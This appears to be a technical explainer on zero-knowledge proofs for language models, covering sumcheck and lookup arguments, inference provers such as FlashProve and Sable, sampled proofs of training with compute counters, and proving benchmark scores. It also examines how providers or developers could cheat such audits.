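4. The prover shows, using its commitments, that A(2, 10) = 15 and B(10, 3) = 76. The verifier checks that 15 × 76 = 1,140.

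If the first entry of C were 5, C(2, 3) would be 6. The prover would have to send a false polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 sum to 6, such as 8y² + 36y − 19. At y = 10 this gives 1,141, which differs from the value computed from the committed matrices. The false polynomial agrees with the true one at no more than two points, so checking at a random y almost always detects it.

These matrices need one round because y takes only two values. For matrices with 4,096 columns, the prover writes the column number as 12 binary digits, and the protocol takes 12 rounds, one for each digit. According to *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the chance that a false claim survives is at most the number of rounds times the degree of the polynomial, divided by the field size, p. For 12 rounds and degree 2, that bound is 24/p.

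With a prime of about 2^31, a cheating attempt has roughly a one in 89 million chance of passing. A cheat who can test attempts on their own computer could eventually find one that passes. Solberg therefore keeps the model's numbers in the small field but draws the random points for these rounds from a larger field with about 2^124 elements.

### Looking up the non-linear steps

Sumcheck works well for additions and multiplications. A transformer also needs exponentials, for example in *softmax*, the step that turns scores into proportions adding up to 1. Computing an exponential accurately with only additions and multiplications would take a great many of them. The prover can instead publish a table of all allowed inputs with their outputs and show that every pair it used is in the table. The same technique can prove that a remainder lies between 0 and 15, using a table of those 16 numbers.

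Checking the pairs one by one would be slow and would reveal them. An argument called LogUp checks them all together. Suppose the table contains 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the prover looked up 1, 3 and 1. It commits to a count for each row: 0, 2, 0, 1. The verifier then tests, at a random X, whether

1/(X − 1) + 1/(X − 3) + 1/(X − 1) = 2/(X − 1) + 1/(X − 3).

If the prover had used the value 5, the left side would contain the term 1/(X − 5), and no row of the table would give a matching term. For a table of input-output pairs, the prover first uses random multipliers to combine each pair into one number.

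This test can miss false values when the number of lookups is larger than p. If a dishonest prover uses the false value 5 exactly p times, the false terms add p/(X − 5) to the left side, which is zero because p equals zero in the field. Solberg counts 7.2 × 10^11 lookups, more than 300 times p, in a proof for a text of 16,384 tokens, and splits them into 726 groups, each small enough to be safe.

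Lookups account for much of the work of generating a proof. A proof for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32.5 billion parameters, uses about 26 million lookups per token. Jo (2026) proves in *A Separation Principle for Lookup-Based zkML* that one common type of lookup argument takes the same work per lookup whatever function the table contains. Replacing softmax with a mathematically simpler function would therefore not reduce the work per lookup. To reduce the total work, a developer has to design the model to need fewer lookups.

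### Joining the parts into one proof

The prover usually works backwards from the output. It first shows that the chosen token had the highest score. The sumcheck for the scores leaves a claim still to be proved about the last layer's output, from which the scores were computed. The proof for that layer leaves a claim about its own input, and so on down to the first layer. The first layer's input comes from the prompt, which the verifier knows, so the verifier can check the last claim itself.

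*NanoZK* (2026) gives each layer a separate proof and links the proofs with hashes, so that the output of one layer has to be the input of the next. Many machines can then work on the layers at the same time. Checking all the proofs for a 12-layer model takes about 22 milliseconds.

The protocols described so far need a verifier who asks random questions. To turn them into a zkSNARK, the prover computes each question by hashing everything it has sent so far. The prover can't predict the hash before fixing its messages, so the hash serves much the same purpose as a live verifier's random question.

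Proofs for large models can still be many megabytes in size. One way to shrink them is *recursion*, in which the prover makes a second proof showing that a verifier would accept the first. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) uses recursion to get proofs of constant size for a version of the DeepSeek model. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B is 134.8 MiB. Solberg plans to add recursion to Sable but has built only parts of the recursion so far.

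### Systems before FlashProve

Early systems proved the outputs of small image classifiers. ZKML, from 2024, translated models into circuits for Halo2, a general-purpose proof system. In the same year, zkLLM combined sumcheck with lookups designed for transformers and handled models with up to 13 billion parameters. Committing to the weights took 986 seconds on an Nvidia A100, in addition to the time for each proof, but this step is needed only once per model.

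In *zkGPT*, Qu, Sun and colleagues took 21.8 seconds on a 16-core processor to prove that an output came from GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. They report that zkLLM took 15.8 seconds for the same model.

Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026) at the company Lagrange Labs and several universities developed *DeepProve*, a system for verifying a language model's inference from end to end. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) builds zkSNARKs for hosted models from reusable modules.

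zkLLM and zkGPT proved much smaller models than the ones that leading developers sell. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that before November 2026, a model with 400 billion parameters had been proved only once, and that the proof took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens.

### FlashProve

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype that the company's Frontier Red Team built with researchers at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. They tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter *mixture of experts* in which each layer contains many alternative blocks of weights and each token passes through only a few of them.

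With this design, the proof takes much less computation because the prover only processes the roughly 17 billion parameters that a token uses. The prover also handles requests in batches after the model has answered, and loads the weights from ordinary memory one layer at a time. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) lists these three choices as the main reasons for the prover's speed. The prover runs on one Nvidia H100 with 24 processor cores and about 290 GB of memory.

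FlashProve proves a batch of 24 requests of 1,024 tokens each at 111 tokens a second, finishing in just under four minutes. It proves a single request at 17 tokens a second, which takes about a minute. A batch of 64 reaches 123 tokens a second but is unreliable on cards with 80 GB of memory. Even for a single request, the rate is about 900 times that of the earlier 14.3-hour proof, though different hardware may explain part of the gain.

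Each proof is 18.78 MB. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one. The verifier doesn't need a GPU or the model's weights, only a 6.5 MB commitment that it downloads once. The provider takes about 39 minutes to produce the commitment.

According to Solberg, a commitment can serve at most 688,127 batches before it stops hiding the weights. At 24 requests per batch, that is about 16.5 million requests, or less than two days of traffic for a service with 10 million requests a day. The provider then has to publish a new commitment, which will look unrelated to the old one even if the weights are the same, so an auditor would need separate evidence that the model hadn't changed.

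Such a service would also need more than 1,000 H100s to prove all 10 million requests, because each can prove about 9,400 a day at 1,024 tokens per request. Several proposals therefore have the provider prove only some requests or layers.

The rate of 111 tokens a second includes all the tokens the prover processes, even those in the prompt. Solberg, whose own system competes with FlashProve, points out that under the default policy each proof checks only one output token, the greedy choice that follows a window of up to 1,024 tokens. A batch of 24 proofs therefore confirms 24 output tokens in 223 seconds. Checking every token of a 200-token reply this way would take 200 proofs, totaling almost 4 GB.

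FlashProve has another policy that checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard than greedy choice. Neither policy checks sampling, which most chat services use. A provider can also cut a reply short, and the proof will still be valid for the shorter reply.

Sable covers the whole reply, including the rule for when to stop and any random choices, which must be derived from a seed that the provider doesn't control. It also handles texts of up to 16,384 tokens, but it does not hide the weights. The table compares the two with earlier systems, mostly using figures that Solberg collected. The last column gives the proving time per active parameter per token, in trillionths of a second.

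| System | Model | Hides weights | Tokens | Hardware | Proving time | Time per parameter and token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | Yes | 2,048 | A100 | 803 s | 30.2 |
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 124 million | Yes | Not stated | 16-core processor | 21.8 s | – |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion (about 16 billion in use) | Yes | 24 × 1,024 | H100 | 223 s | 0.56 |
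| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32.5 billion | No | 4,096 | RTX PRO 6000 | 92.5 s | 0.69 |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B, 32.5 billion | No | 16,384 | RTX PRO 6000 | 397.5 s | 0.75 |

Per parameter and token, FlashProve is about 54 times as fast as zkLLM, partly because it uses newer chips. FlashProve and Sable are closer in speed. FlashProve's result is more impressive in that it also hides the weights, but Sable handles longer texts, and some of the work grows with the square of the text's length.

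FlashProve has a context limit of 1,024 tokens, or under 1,000 words of English, which must cover the prompt, any instructions the provider adds and the reply. This is too short for most work with documents or code. Anthropic describes the release as "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda".

### What the Lean verifier establishes

An error in a proof system can be worse than having no proof, because people will trust the false results. Constantin reports that Anthropic's model Claude helped to build FlashProve, and that its design choices can be hard to audit. The team therefore wrote the main security guarantees in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical proof.

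FlashProve has two verifiers, a fast one in C++ for daily use and a slow one in Lean that serves as the reference. The Lean proofs establish that the slow verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers, and that the protocol is complete and zero-knowledge. The two verifiers agreed on every test proof, but nobody has proved that they always will.

People still have to check whether the theorem is the right one. Pogorelec explains that FlashProve exists in three versions (the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code) and that Anthropic does not promise that they match. If the Lean description of the model left out a layer, every proof about it could be valid and still concern the wrong model. A reviewer has to read the Lean statements and compare them with the paper, and the team provides a visual tool to help.

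Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives similar advice. A successful check is an important signal, but if an AI wrote the Lean code, readers should run some tests before relying on it. Lean itself has also had a soundness bug, which its developers described in August 2026.

No part of the prover has been formally verified. This matters little for soundness, since a sound verifier rejects proofs of false statements however they were produced. The risk is greater for the provider, because if a bug made the prover reuse random numbers that should be fresh, its proofs could be valid and still leak the weights.

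### How the baseline changes the overhead

Anthropic reports that proving takes about 72 times the GPU time of ordinary inference, and about 94 times at the heaviest load it tested. For the comparison, it ran Maverick in 8-bit floating point (FP8) on eight H100s with vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. The prover handled 111 tokens a second, so a ratio of 72 implies that each GPU in the ordinary system handled about 8,000.

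That speed is possible because the ordinary system was mainly processing text it already had. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) describes the baseline as *prefill* time, which is the time this processing takes. A server can process all the tokens of a prompt together but has to generate its reply one token at a time, which takes much longer per token.

Prefill is a fair baseline for a proof that processes 1,024 tokens and checks the next one, because the server would do the same work, but it is a poor baseline for proving a whole reply. The default policy requires a separate proof for each output token, so the overhead would be far above 94. The looser policy needs only one proof for the whole reply, and the ratio of proving time to the time the server spent generating the reply would be below 72.

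Solberg's results show how much the measured overhead depends on the baseline. Proving 4,096 tokens of Qwen2.5-32B takes 50 times as long as running the model in Sable's own integer software, but about 90 times as long as running it in FP8 with SGLang, another common serving program. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, the overhead appears to be only 17 times, mainly because Sable's software generates text very slowly with this model. Compared with prefill alone, the overhead is 41 times.

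The absolute cost is more useful for planning an audit. Solberg puts it at 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request to Qwen2.5-32B, at public chip rental prices. FlashProve needs about nine seconds of H100 time per request in full batches.

### The proved model and the served model

FlashProve's proofs cover an integer version of Maverick, made from a third party's 4-bit copy of the weights. A company that serves the usual 16-bit or 8-bit floating-point version is running a different function. According to Solberg, the integer model chose a different next token from the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another.

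An honest provider can therefore fail the audit. If mismatches occurred independently at 6.8% of positions, a greedily decoded 100-token reply from the 16-bit model would fully match the integer model less than once in a thousand times. The real match rate is probably higher, because models tend to make more confident predictions on text they generated than on the encyclopedia articles used in this test. Even so, the auditor would have to accept some mismatches, and a dishonest provider could hide alterations among them. With an error rate of several percent, the auditor would not notice an alteration that affected 0.03% of tokens.

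Failed proofs can also leak information. Song points out that hidden numbers inside the model determine whether the integer model matches the served one. Someone who sends enough requests and notes which replies arrive without a proof can learn something about those numbers, even if the proofs themselves reveal nothing.

Deterministic execution would make the floating-point model give the same numbers each time, which would make two runs comparable. The proof would still describe an integer function, not the floating-point model.

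The provider could avoid the mismatch by serving the integer model to customers. Sable does this, which somewhat reduces quality. Solberg compared the perplexity of the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B with that of the 16-bit original and an FP8 version. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so lower is better.

| | 16-bit original | FP8 version | Sable's integer version |
|---|---|---|---|
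| Perplexity on WikiText-2 | 5.151 | 5.186 | 5.580 |
| Same greedy token as the original | – | 95.5% | 86.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 83.2% | 83.0% | 81.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 88.6% | 88.4% | 88.0% |

The losses on the two benchmarks are small, though customers may not want to pay for a model that is slightly worse and slower. Part of the loss comes from the small field. When Solberg stored two quantities in each layer with 12 bits instead of 8, more than a third of the perplexity gap disappeared. But some of the resulting numbers were too large for the lookup tables, so the prover could not handle this version.

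Song proposes leaving the served model unchanged and proving that its floating-point results are close enough. During inference, the software records the numbers that pass between the main steps. The prover later picks some of these steps at random and shows that each result lies within a margin around a reference value. The margin comes from published limits on how much each operation may round. Each step starts from the recorded numbers, not from the reference values, so small differences do not build up from layer to layer. In tests on five models, all of the roughly 1.85 million honestly computed blocks of matrix operations fell within the margin.

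A margin wide enough to accept all honest rounding also allows some cheating. A provider can skip the parts of a long text that barely affect the next token, because skipping them changes the result no more than rounding does. For one small model and texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, Song estimates that a provider could avoid up to 34–55% of the computation this way if the proof covers only the outputs of these steps.

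The method is also at an earlier stage than FlashProve. Song reports 450 seconds of GPU time for a proof about a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and has not yet finished proving mathematically that this version of the prover hides the weights.

A proof of inference does not show which model first generated the answer. A provider could generate a reply with a cheaper model, run the committed model on it afterwards, and produce a valid proof if every token matches. Under an exact greedy check, this does not harm the customer, because the text is what the committed model would have written. FlashProve's other policy uses a looser check, so the cheaper model's tokens can differ from the committed model's and still pass.

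If evaluators test the floating-point model and the provider later proves answers from the integer model, the test scores and the proofs concern different functions. Evaluators who want their results to apply to the proved answers have to test the integer version and ask for proofs of the test answers under the commitment that customers will use.

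## Proving how a model was trained

A proof of training has to show which initial weights, data and procedure the developer used to produce the finished weights, which a proof of inference takes as given. A proof of training could let a regulator check a developer's figure for training compute instead of trusting it.

Researchers have proved the training of very simple models, and single fine-tuning steps of models with up to 13 billion parameters. Nobody has proved the training of a leading language model. A design from June 2026 would make this practical by checking a random sample of the work, but nobody has built it yet.

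### Why training is harder to prove than inference

Training repeats one step many times. In each step, the model processes a batch of data (the *forward pass*), the software works out how each weight contributed to the error (the *backward pass*, or backpropagation), and an *optimiser* adjusts the weights.

If a model has a single weight, w = 2, and predicts w × x, it predicts 6 for an input of 3. If the right answer is 5, the prediction is 1 too high, and the *gradient* (how fast half the squared error grows as the weight grows) is 1 × 3 = 3. With a step size of 0.1, the new weight is 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.7. A proof of inference covers only the prediction, but a proof of training also has to cover the gradient and the new weight. The next training step starts from that new weight.

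In a transformer, the forward pass multiplies a matrix of inputs A by a matrix of weights B to get C = AB. If G is the gradient for C, the backward pass needs two more products:

- GBᵀ, the gradient that goes back to the previous layer
- AᵀG, the gradient for the weights

Training takes about three times as much matrix multiplication as a forward pass. Adam, a common optimiser, also keeps two running averages for every weight and uses a square root and a division to update each one. A model with 405 billion weights therefore needs 405 billion square roots and as many divisions at every step. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) gives gradients, optimiser data and random sampling as the reasons proofs of training are so much larger. According to Xia and colleagues, proving one limited fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total, and fits on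 one 80 GB card only because the prover handles the layers one at a time.

For inference, a developer can keep reusing one commitment to the weights. In full training, every weight can change at every step.

Rounding also matters more in training than in answering, because a small difference in the first step changes the weights that the second step starts from. A proof about a whole-number copy of the run would therefore be about different weights from the ones the developer has. If a whole-number copy of a finished model picks a different token, the rest of that answer may change too, but the weights stay the same, so other answers are unaffected. Training is also spread over thousands of chips, which add up their gradients after each step, and the order of the additions affects the rounding.

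### What researchers have proved so far

Sanjam Garg and colleagues, including Policharla, proved that a logistic regression, one of the simplest statistical models, had been trained on a 4 GB dataset. Producing the proof took about 4,000 times as much work as the training, and the proof was less than a tenth of the size of the data. They built on *MPC-in-the-head*, a method in which the prover simulates a multi-party computation on its own and lets the verifier inspect part of it. Such proofs take relatively little computation to produce but grow with the size of the computation being proved. The group kept its proof small by replacing the training data, which would have been the largest part of the proof, with a short commitment.

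In *zkDL* (2023), Sun and Zhang presented what they describe as the first zero-knowledge proof of deep learning training. Their system handles image models with tens of millions of parameters. Training has to run in order, but afterward the prover knows all the intermediate weights, so zkDL can combine the proofs for different layers and steps instead of proving each in turn.

Kaizen, the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), proves repeated steps of gradient descent without requiring the developer to set the number of steps in advance. *zkLLMPoT* reports that each step takes about 15 minutes to prove for a 10-million-parameter version of VGG-11, an image classifier. At that speed, proving 10,000 steps would take more than three months.

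Proofs of training for large language models have so far needed a shortcut called *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to some of the matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, the addition can be the product of a 4,096 × 16 matrix and a 16 × 4,096 matrix, so the developer trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Because the original weights don't change, the developer needs to commit to them only once.

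VeriLoRA, by Guofu Liao and colleagues, proves the forward pass, backward pass and update of one LoRA step. For a 13-billion-parameter model, they report about 250 seconds on an Nvidia A100. Xia and colleagues, one of whom also worked on VeriLoRA, measured it again on an A100 with 80 GB of memory:

| Model size | Input tokens | Time to prove | Time to check | Peak GPU memory | Proving time relative to an ordinary step |
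|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 64 | 38 s | 12 s | 13.6 GB | 5,000 times |
| 7 billion | 512 | 76 s | 18 s | 18.5 GB | 9,000 times |
| 7 billion | 2,048 | 253 s | 40 s | 39.9 GB | 11,100 times |
| 13 billion | 64 | 45 s | 13 s | 20.6 GB | – |
| 13 billion | 512 | 95 s | 20 s | 27.2 GB | – |
| 13 billion | 2,048 | 327 s | 47 s | 56.2 GB | – |

Proofs for a LoRA run of 1,000 steps would take one GPU less than four days, at 327 seconds each. That is practical for a company that wants to prove how it adapted a model, although the auditor would need about 13 hours to check the proofs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* describes a system that folds the proofs of all steps into one certificate. Xia and colleagues list it as taking 17 to 31 seconds per step on two to four 80 GB GPUs, but they give no model size, so it is hard to compare with VeriLoRA.

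These results don't carry over easily to *pre-training*, the long first phase in which a model learns from most of its data. In VeriLoRA, the part of the proof that deals with the fixed weights takes about 12 seconds regardless of input length, but pre-training has no fixed weights.

Some researchers avoid proving the training steps. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, base the proof on how close the finished model is to the best possible one. *zkLLMPoT* proves that a committed model reaches a claimed result on inputs chosen by the auditor, and the resources this requires do not depend on the length of training. This may be enough for an auditor who cares about the finished model. It can't establish how much compute the developer used, since a good result can come from a short run or a long one. According to the survey *Crypto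 x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), which statements about modern training are useful and feasible to prove is an open research question.

### Commitments before and during training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues start from the idea that a developer can commit to everything during training and prove only the parts an auditor asks about. Their design covers the pre-training of dense models, and they work out its costs for a run like Meta's for Llama 3.1 405B, with a budget of $100 million.

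Before training, the developer publishes the combined hash of the specification, the dataset and the starting weights. The specification describes one complete training step: the operations in each layer, the number formats, the order in which chips add their results, the batch size, and the random seed that decides which data comes next. The specification stays secret. Balan and colleagues point out that proofs of training normally reveal the training procedure, often a trade secret, because the public checking program contains it. Here the checking program is the same for every model and reads the specification as a private input. An outsider can infer only the number of layers and the model's approximate size.

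During training, the GPUs compute Merkle roots for each layer's input, its output and four intermediate results of *attention*, the part of a layer that relates tokens to one another. With six roots per layer and 126 layers, each step produces 756 roots. The developer publishes them in a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before, so changing an old step would change every later entry. The auditor signs the end of the chain and only then reveals which steps it will check.

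The design also needs a device that records the traffic between machines, so that the auditor can compare the chain with a record the developer did not produce. Without it, the developer could invent a chain for a run that never happened.

### Proving the first step and the challenged steps

The first proof, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call the *genesis proof*, connects the published hash to real computation. The auditor picks random items from the committed dataset. The developer runs one full training step on them from the committed starting weights, then proves that it used those items and followed the specification. The developer couldn't have prepared the result in advance, because it published the hash before it knew which items the auditor would pick.

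Later proofs work in a similar way:

1. The auditor names a step, a set of numbers from that step and some random positions in the set.
2. The developer loads a stored copy of the weights and runs the step again on its GPUs.
3. It passes the results to a *zero-knowledge virtual machine*, software that runs an ordinary program and proves that the program ran correctly.
4. The program checks that the results match the Merkle roots from the original run.
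5. It recalculates the selected numbers with the same rounding as the GPU and compares them.

Earlier systems prove a whole-number version of the model. In this design, the proof describes the floating-point calculation itself by splitting each number into whole-number parts. As a decimal example, suppose a chip keeps three digits and multiplies 1.23 × 10² by 4.56 × 10¹. The proof shows that 123 × 456 = 56,088, that the exponents add up correctly, and that 5.61 × 10³ is the nearest three-digit result. These checks use only whole-number arithmetic, so they fit into a finite field.

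This precision is expensive. Freivalds' check no longer works, because its two sides add numbers in a different order and can round to different results even when the product is right. The alternative is to recompute individual entries at a cost of about 90 *constraints*, the equations a proof has to satisfy, for each multiplication and addition. Checking every entry of a single matrix product in one layer would take about 5 × 10¹³ constraints. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues instead have the auditor sample 4,605 entries from most products, which brings a whole step with 126 layers down to 2.6 × 10¹³. They project the following costs:

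| What the developer proves | Time on 1,024 GPUs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One operation | 20 seconds | $12 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 1.8 minutes | $60 |
| Six consecutive layers, forward or backward | 11 minutes | $360 |
| A full step | 7 hours | $14,000 |

For a run of 100,000 steps, they suggest a mix of 10,000 single operations, 500 single layers, 100 chains of six layers and 10 full steps. The total cost is about $326,000, or 0.33% of the training budget.

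The figure for a full step is probably too low for real training, because it assumes a batch of 2,048 tokens. By the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D, a run with the compute of Llama 3.1 405B processes about 15.6 trillion tokens, or 156 million per step if there are 100,000 steps. Each entry of a weight's gradient is a sum over all the tokens in the batch, so checking even one entry takes more work as the batch grows.

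### The compute counter

Before training, the developer can also commit to limits that it will not exceed. The most relevant for current law is a limit on total compute. Each proof of a step then includes a running total:

F(t) = F(t − 1) + F_step, with F(t) ≤ F_max

Here F(t) is the number of operations used up to step t, F_step is the number used in one step, and F_max is the declared maximum. The program calculates F_step from the secret specification. If the developer exceeds F_max, it can't produce a valid proof for the next step.

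The Llama run used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations over 100,000 steps, or 3.8 × 10²⁰ per step. If a developer with steps of this size had declared a maximum of 10²⁵, the European threshold for systemic risk, the counter would stay below the limit for 26,315 steps and go just over it on the next. Proving the addition and comparison takes almost no computation.

The developer proves only the steps that the auditor selects, so the counter is not backed by a proof of every step. If every step follows the same specification, the auditor can still calculate the total by counting the steps in the hash chain and multiplying by F_step.

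A developer that wants to hide compute has to make the specification or the chain misleading. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider four ways to do this:

- **A wider model.** The real weight matrices are larger than declared, so their Merkle trees have a different shape. Opening one weight in the genesis proof reveals the difference.
- **A deeper model.** The error passes back through undeclared layers, so the gradient at the last declared layer doesn't match the specification.
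- **More data.** Some steps use items that are not in the committed dataset, and the developer can't show a Merkle path for them.
- **More steps.** The device on the network records more rounds of communication than the chain has steps.

If the developer uses α times as much data as it declared, a randomly chosen step uses declared data with probability 1/α, so Q independent checks will find at least one undeclared item with probability 1 − α^(−Q). For a 99% chance of detection, two checks are enough if the developer used ten times as much data as it declared, seven if it used twice as much, and 49 if it used 10% more.

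These shortcuts make auditing compute alone much cheaper than auditing the whole procedure. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a compute audit would cost $15,000 to $25,000, compared with $7 million to $14 million for auditing 500 to 1,000 randomly chosen full steps.

The counter still covers only the run that the developer committed to. It leaves out other compute that counts under the European rules, such as compute used to generate training text. A regulator could treat the counter as reliable evidence for one large item in the total, but would have to check the other items separately.

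### How firm the projections are

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that their design would add about 2% to 10% to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for the Llama run. The largest part of this is deterministic execution, which the developer needs to reproduce a step exactly. In their tests on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight H100s, it slowed training by 1.6% for texts of 2,048 tokens, 3.9% for 4,096 and 8.2% for 8,192. Hashing would add an estimated 0.5% to 1.5%.

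The measurement covers one way of dividing the work among chips. Large runs usually also split individual matrix products among the chips in a machine, and the existing settings that make this deterministic reduce communication speed by 64% or 89%. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect to avoid most of this loss with custom software that has not yet been written. They also assumed the prover's speed rather than measuring it, and the figure of 90 constraints per operation could turn out to be anywhere from 50 to 150.

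The closest existing system, described by Xia and colleagues, slows training by 11% to 36%. It commits to intermediate results during fine-tuning and later reruns a sample of them in trusted hardware, without zero-knowledge proofs. Because the two systems work differently, this does not refute the lower projection, but it is a reason to expect the real figure to be higher than 2%.

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, until mid-2029, compared with six to ten years for special verification chips. The schedule depends on solving 13 open problems, several of which might not be solved. Xia and colleagues cite the paper as *Proposals and challenges for zero-knowledge verification of frontier AI training*, which describes the state of the work better.

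### An overhead of 500,000 times or a few percent

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how countries could check that others follow agreed rules on AI. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite its estimate that zero-knowledge proofs would have an overhead of about 500,000 times for training. The new projection of 2% to 10% is much lower mainly because it assumes that the developer does not have to prove most of the training.

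The 500,000-fold estimate is for existing proof systems, which put the whole computation into the proof. In the new design, the GPUs do the training outside the proof, and the developer later proves a small sample of the results. The 2% to 10% overhead comes from making training reproducible and publishing the commitments, with only a fraction of a percent from the proofs. Proving all 100,000 steps at $14,000 each would cost $1.4 billion, or 14 times the training budget, even though each proof would still check only a sample of the entries.

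The two figures are for audits with different guarantees. With a complete proof, a developer would have practically no chance of hiding even one false operation. A sampled audit is good at finding cheating that affects many steps, but would probably miss one altered step among 100,000. Sampling is usually enough to check a limit on total compute, because a developer can't save or hide much compute in one step. It is a weaker defence against someone slipping a small amount of forbidden data into the training set.

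Baker and colleagues prefer other methods, including one in which the verifier reruns random segments of training on chips that both sides trust. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, also makes reruns in isolated facilities its tentative "plan A", with zero-knowledge proofs as "plan B" if they mature. Rerunning a step takes about as much computation as the step itself, while VeriLoRA's proofs take thousands of times more. But reruns require the developer to let its weights and data into the facility, which some developers or governments may refuse to allow.

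### Models and training runs outside the design

The design does not cover *mixture-of-experts* models, which include DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. In a dense model, the specification determines every operation in advance. In a mixture of experts, scores computed during the run determine which blocks of weights process each token. The developer would also have to commit to these choices, prove that the chosen blocks had the highest scores, and declare a rule for ties.

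It also leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and learns from the rewards they receive. The training data is then the model's own output, so the developer would have to commit to the random seeds used to generate the answers and prove that the right version of the model produced them. If another model gives the rewards, that model's training needs its own commitments. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues recommend starting with tasks where a fixed rule gives the reward, such as writing code that has to pass a set of tests. California's law requires a total that includes reinforcement learning, so a developer couldn't use the counter for that total until it covers this kind of training.

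Training across several data centres is a third gap. The auditor needs to observe every connection between machines, but different organisations may control different parts of the network between the sites.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think all three could be added without a new design. Still, the omissions are serious, because many recent models combine at least two of the three. A version that worked exactly as planned in 2029 might cover few of the models regulators most want to check.

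### Why backpropagation still counts as undemonstrated

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues credit VeriLoRA with proving the backward pass of a model with 13 billion parameters, but they write elsewhere that nobody has demonstrated a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation for a model with at least a million. Kaizen had proved backpropagation for a network with 10 million parameters two years earlier.

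The short version of the claim is too broad, but the detailed statement of the problem is narrower. It requires a proof for a complete transformer of at least a million parameters, in the GPU's floating-point arithmetic, with gradients that match the GPU's bit for bit. VeriLoRA uses whole-number arithmetic and updates only the small added matrices. Kaizen updates all the weights of its model, but that model is an image classifier, and its proofs do not reproduce the GPU's rounding either.

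A successful test on a million-parameter model would show that the planned checks for multiplication, rounding, square roots and division work together in one proof. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this step the riskiest part of their plan, because a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol. A million parameters is tiny for a language model, so the test would provide little evidence about how much computation a full-scale proof would need.

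## Proving that a hidden model has a required property

Regulators and customers usually care less about a single answer than about a general property of the model, such as its score on an exam or whether it treats two groups of people alike. A developer can prove some of these properties by combining many proofs of inference, but proving others requires a calculation on the weights.

### From a test to a provable statement

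The developer first commits to its weights. The developer and the auditor then fix the questions and the rule for marking the answers. The developer runs the model, proves each answer as it would any other output, and proves that the marks add up to the claimed total.

Suppose the test has ten multiple-choice questions with options numbered 1 to 4, and the developer claims that its model gets at least eight right. Both sides know the questions and the answer key, but only the developer sees the model's answers and marks.

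| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key (k) | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Model's answer (a), hidden | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Mark (m), hidden | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The developer commits to the answers and marks and proves four things:

1. The committed model gives these answers to these questions.
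2. Every mark is 0 or 1, so m(m − 1) = 0.
3. Only right answers get a mark of 1, so m(a − k) = 0.
4. The total s is 8, 9 or 10, so (s − 8)(s − 9)(s − 10) = 0.

On question 5, a mark of 1 would give 1 × (2 − 3) = −1, and the third check would fail. Without the second check, a developer with only six right answers could give one of them a mark of 3. The real total is 9, so the fourth check passes. The verifier learns that the model got at least eight right, but not the exact score or which question it got wrong.

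These equations let the developer withhold the mark for a right answer, which is harmless here because it only lowers the total. It would matter if k were the unsafe option for each question and the developer claimed that the model chose it at most twice, because the developer could leave some unsafe answers uncounted. Adding the equation (a − k)v = 1 − m prevents this. If a = k, the left side is 0 whatever v the developer picks, so the mark m must be 1.

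Ten questions are weak evidence even if the proof is sound, because a model that gets half of all such questions right would still score eight or more about 5.5% of the time. Luck and colleagues calculate how large a test should be. Suppose an auditor wants an error rate of at most 5%, draws 10,000 fresh questions after the developer has committed, and passes any model that gets at most 7% of them wrong. A model with a true error rate above 9% then has less than a 0.1% chance of passing. Halving these margins requires four times as many questions.

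### The cost of proving a score

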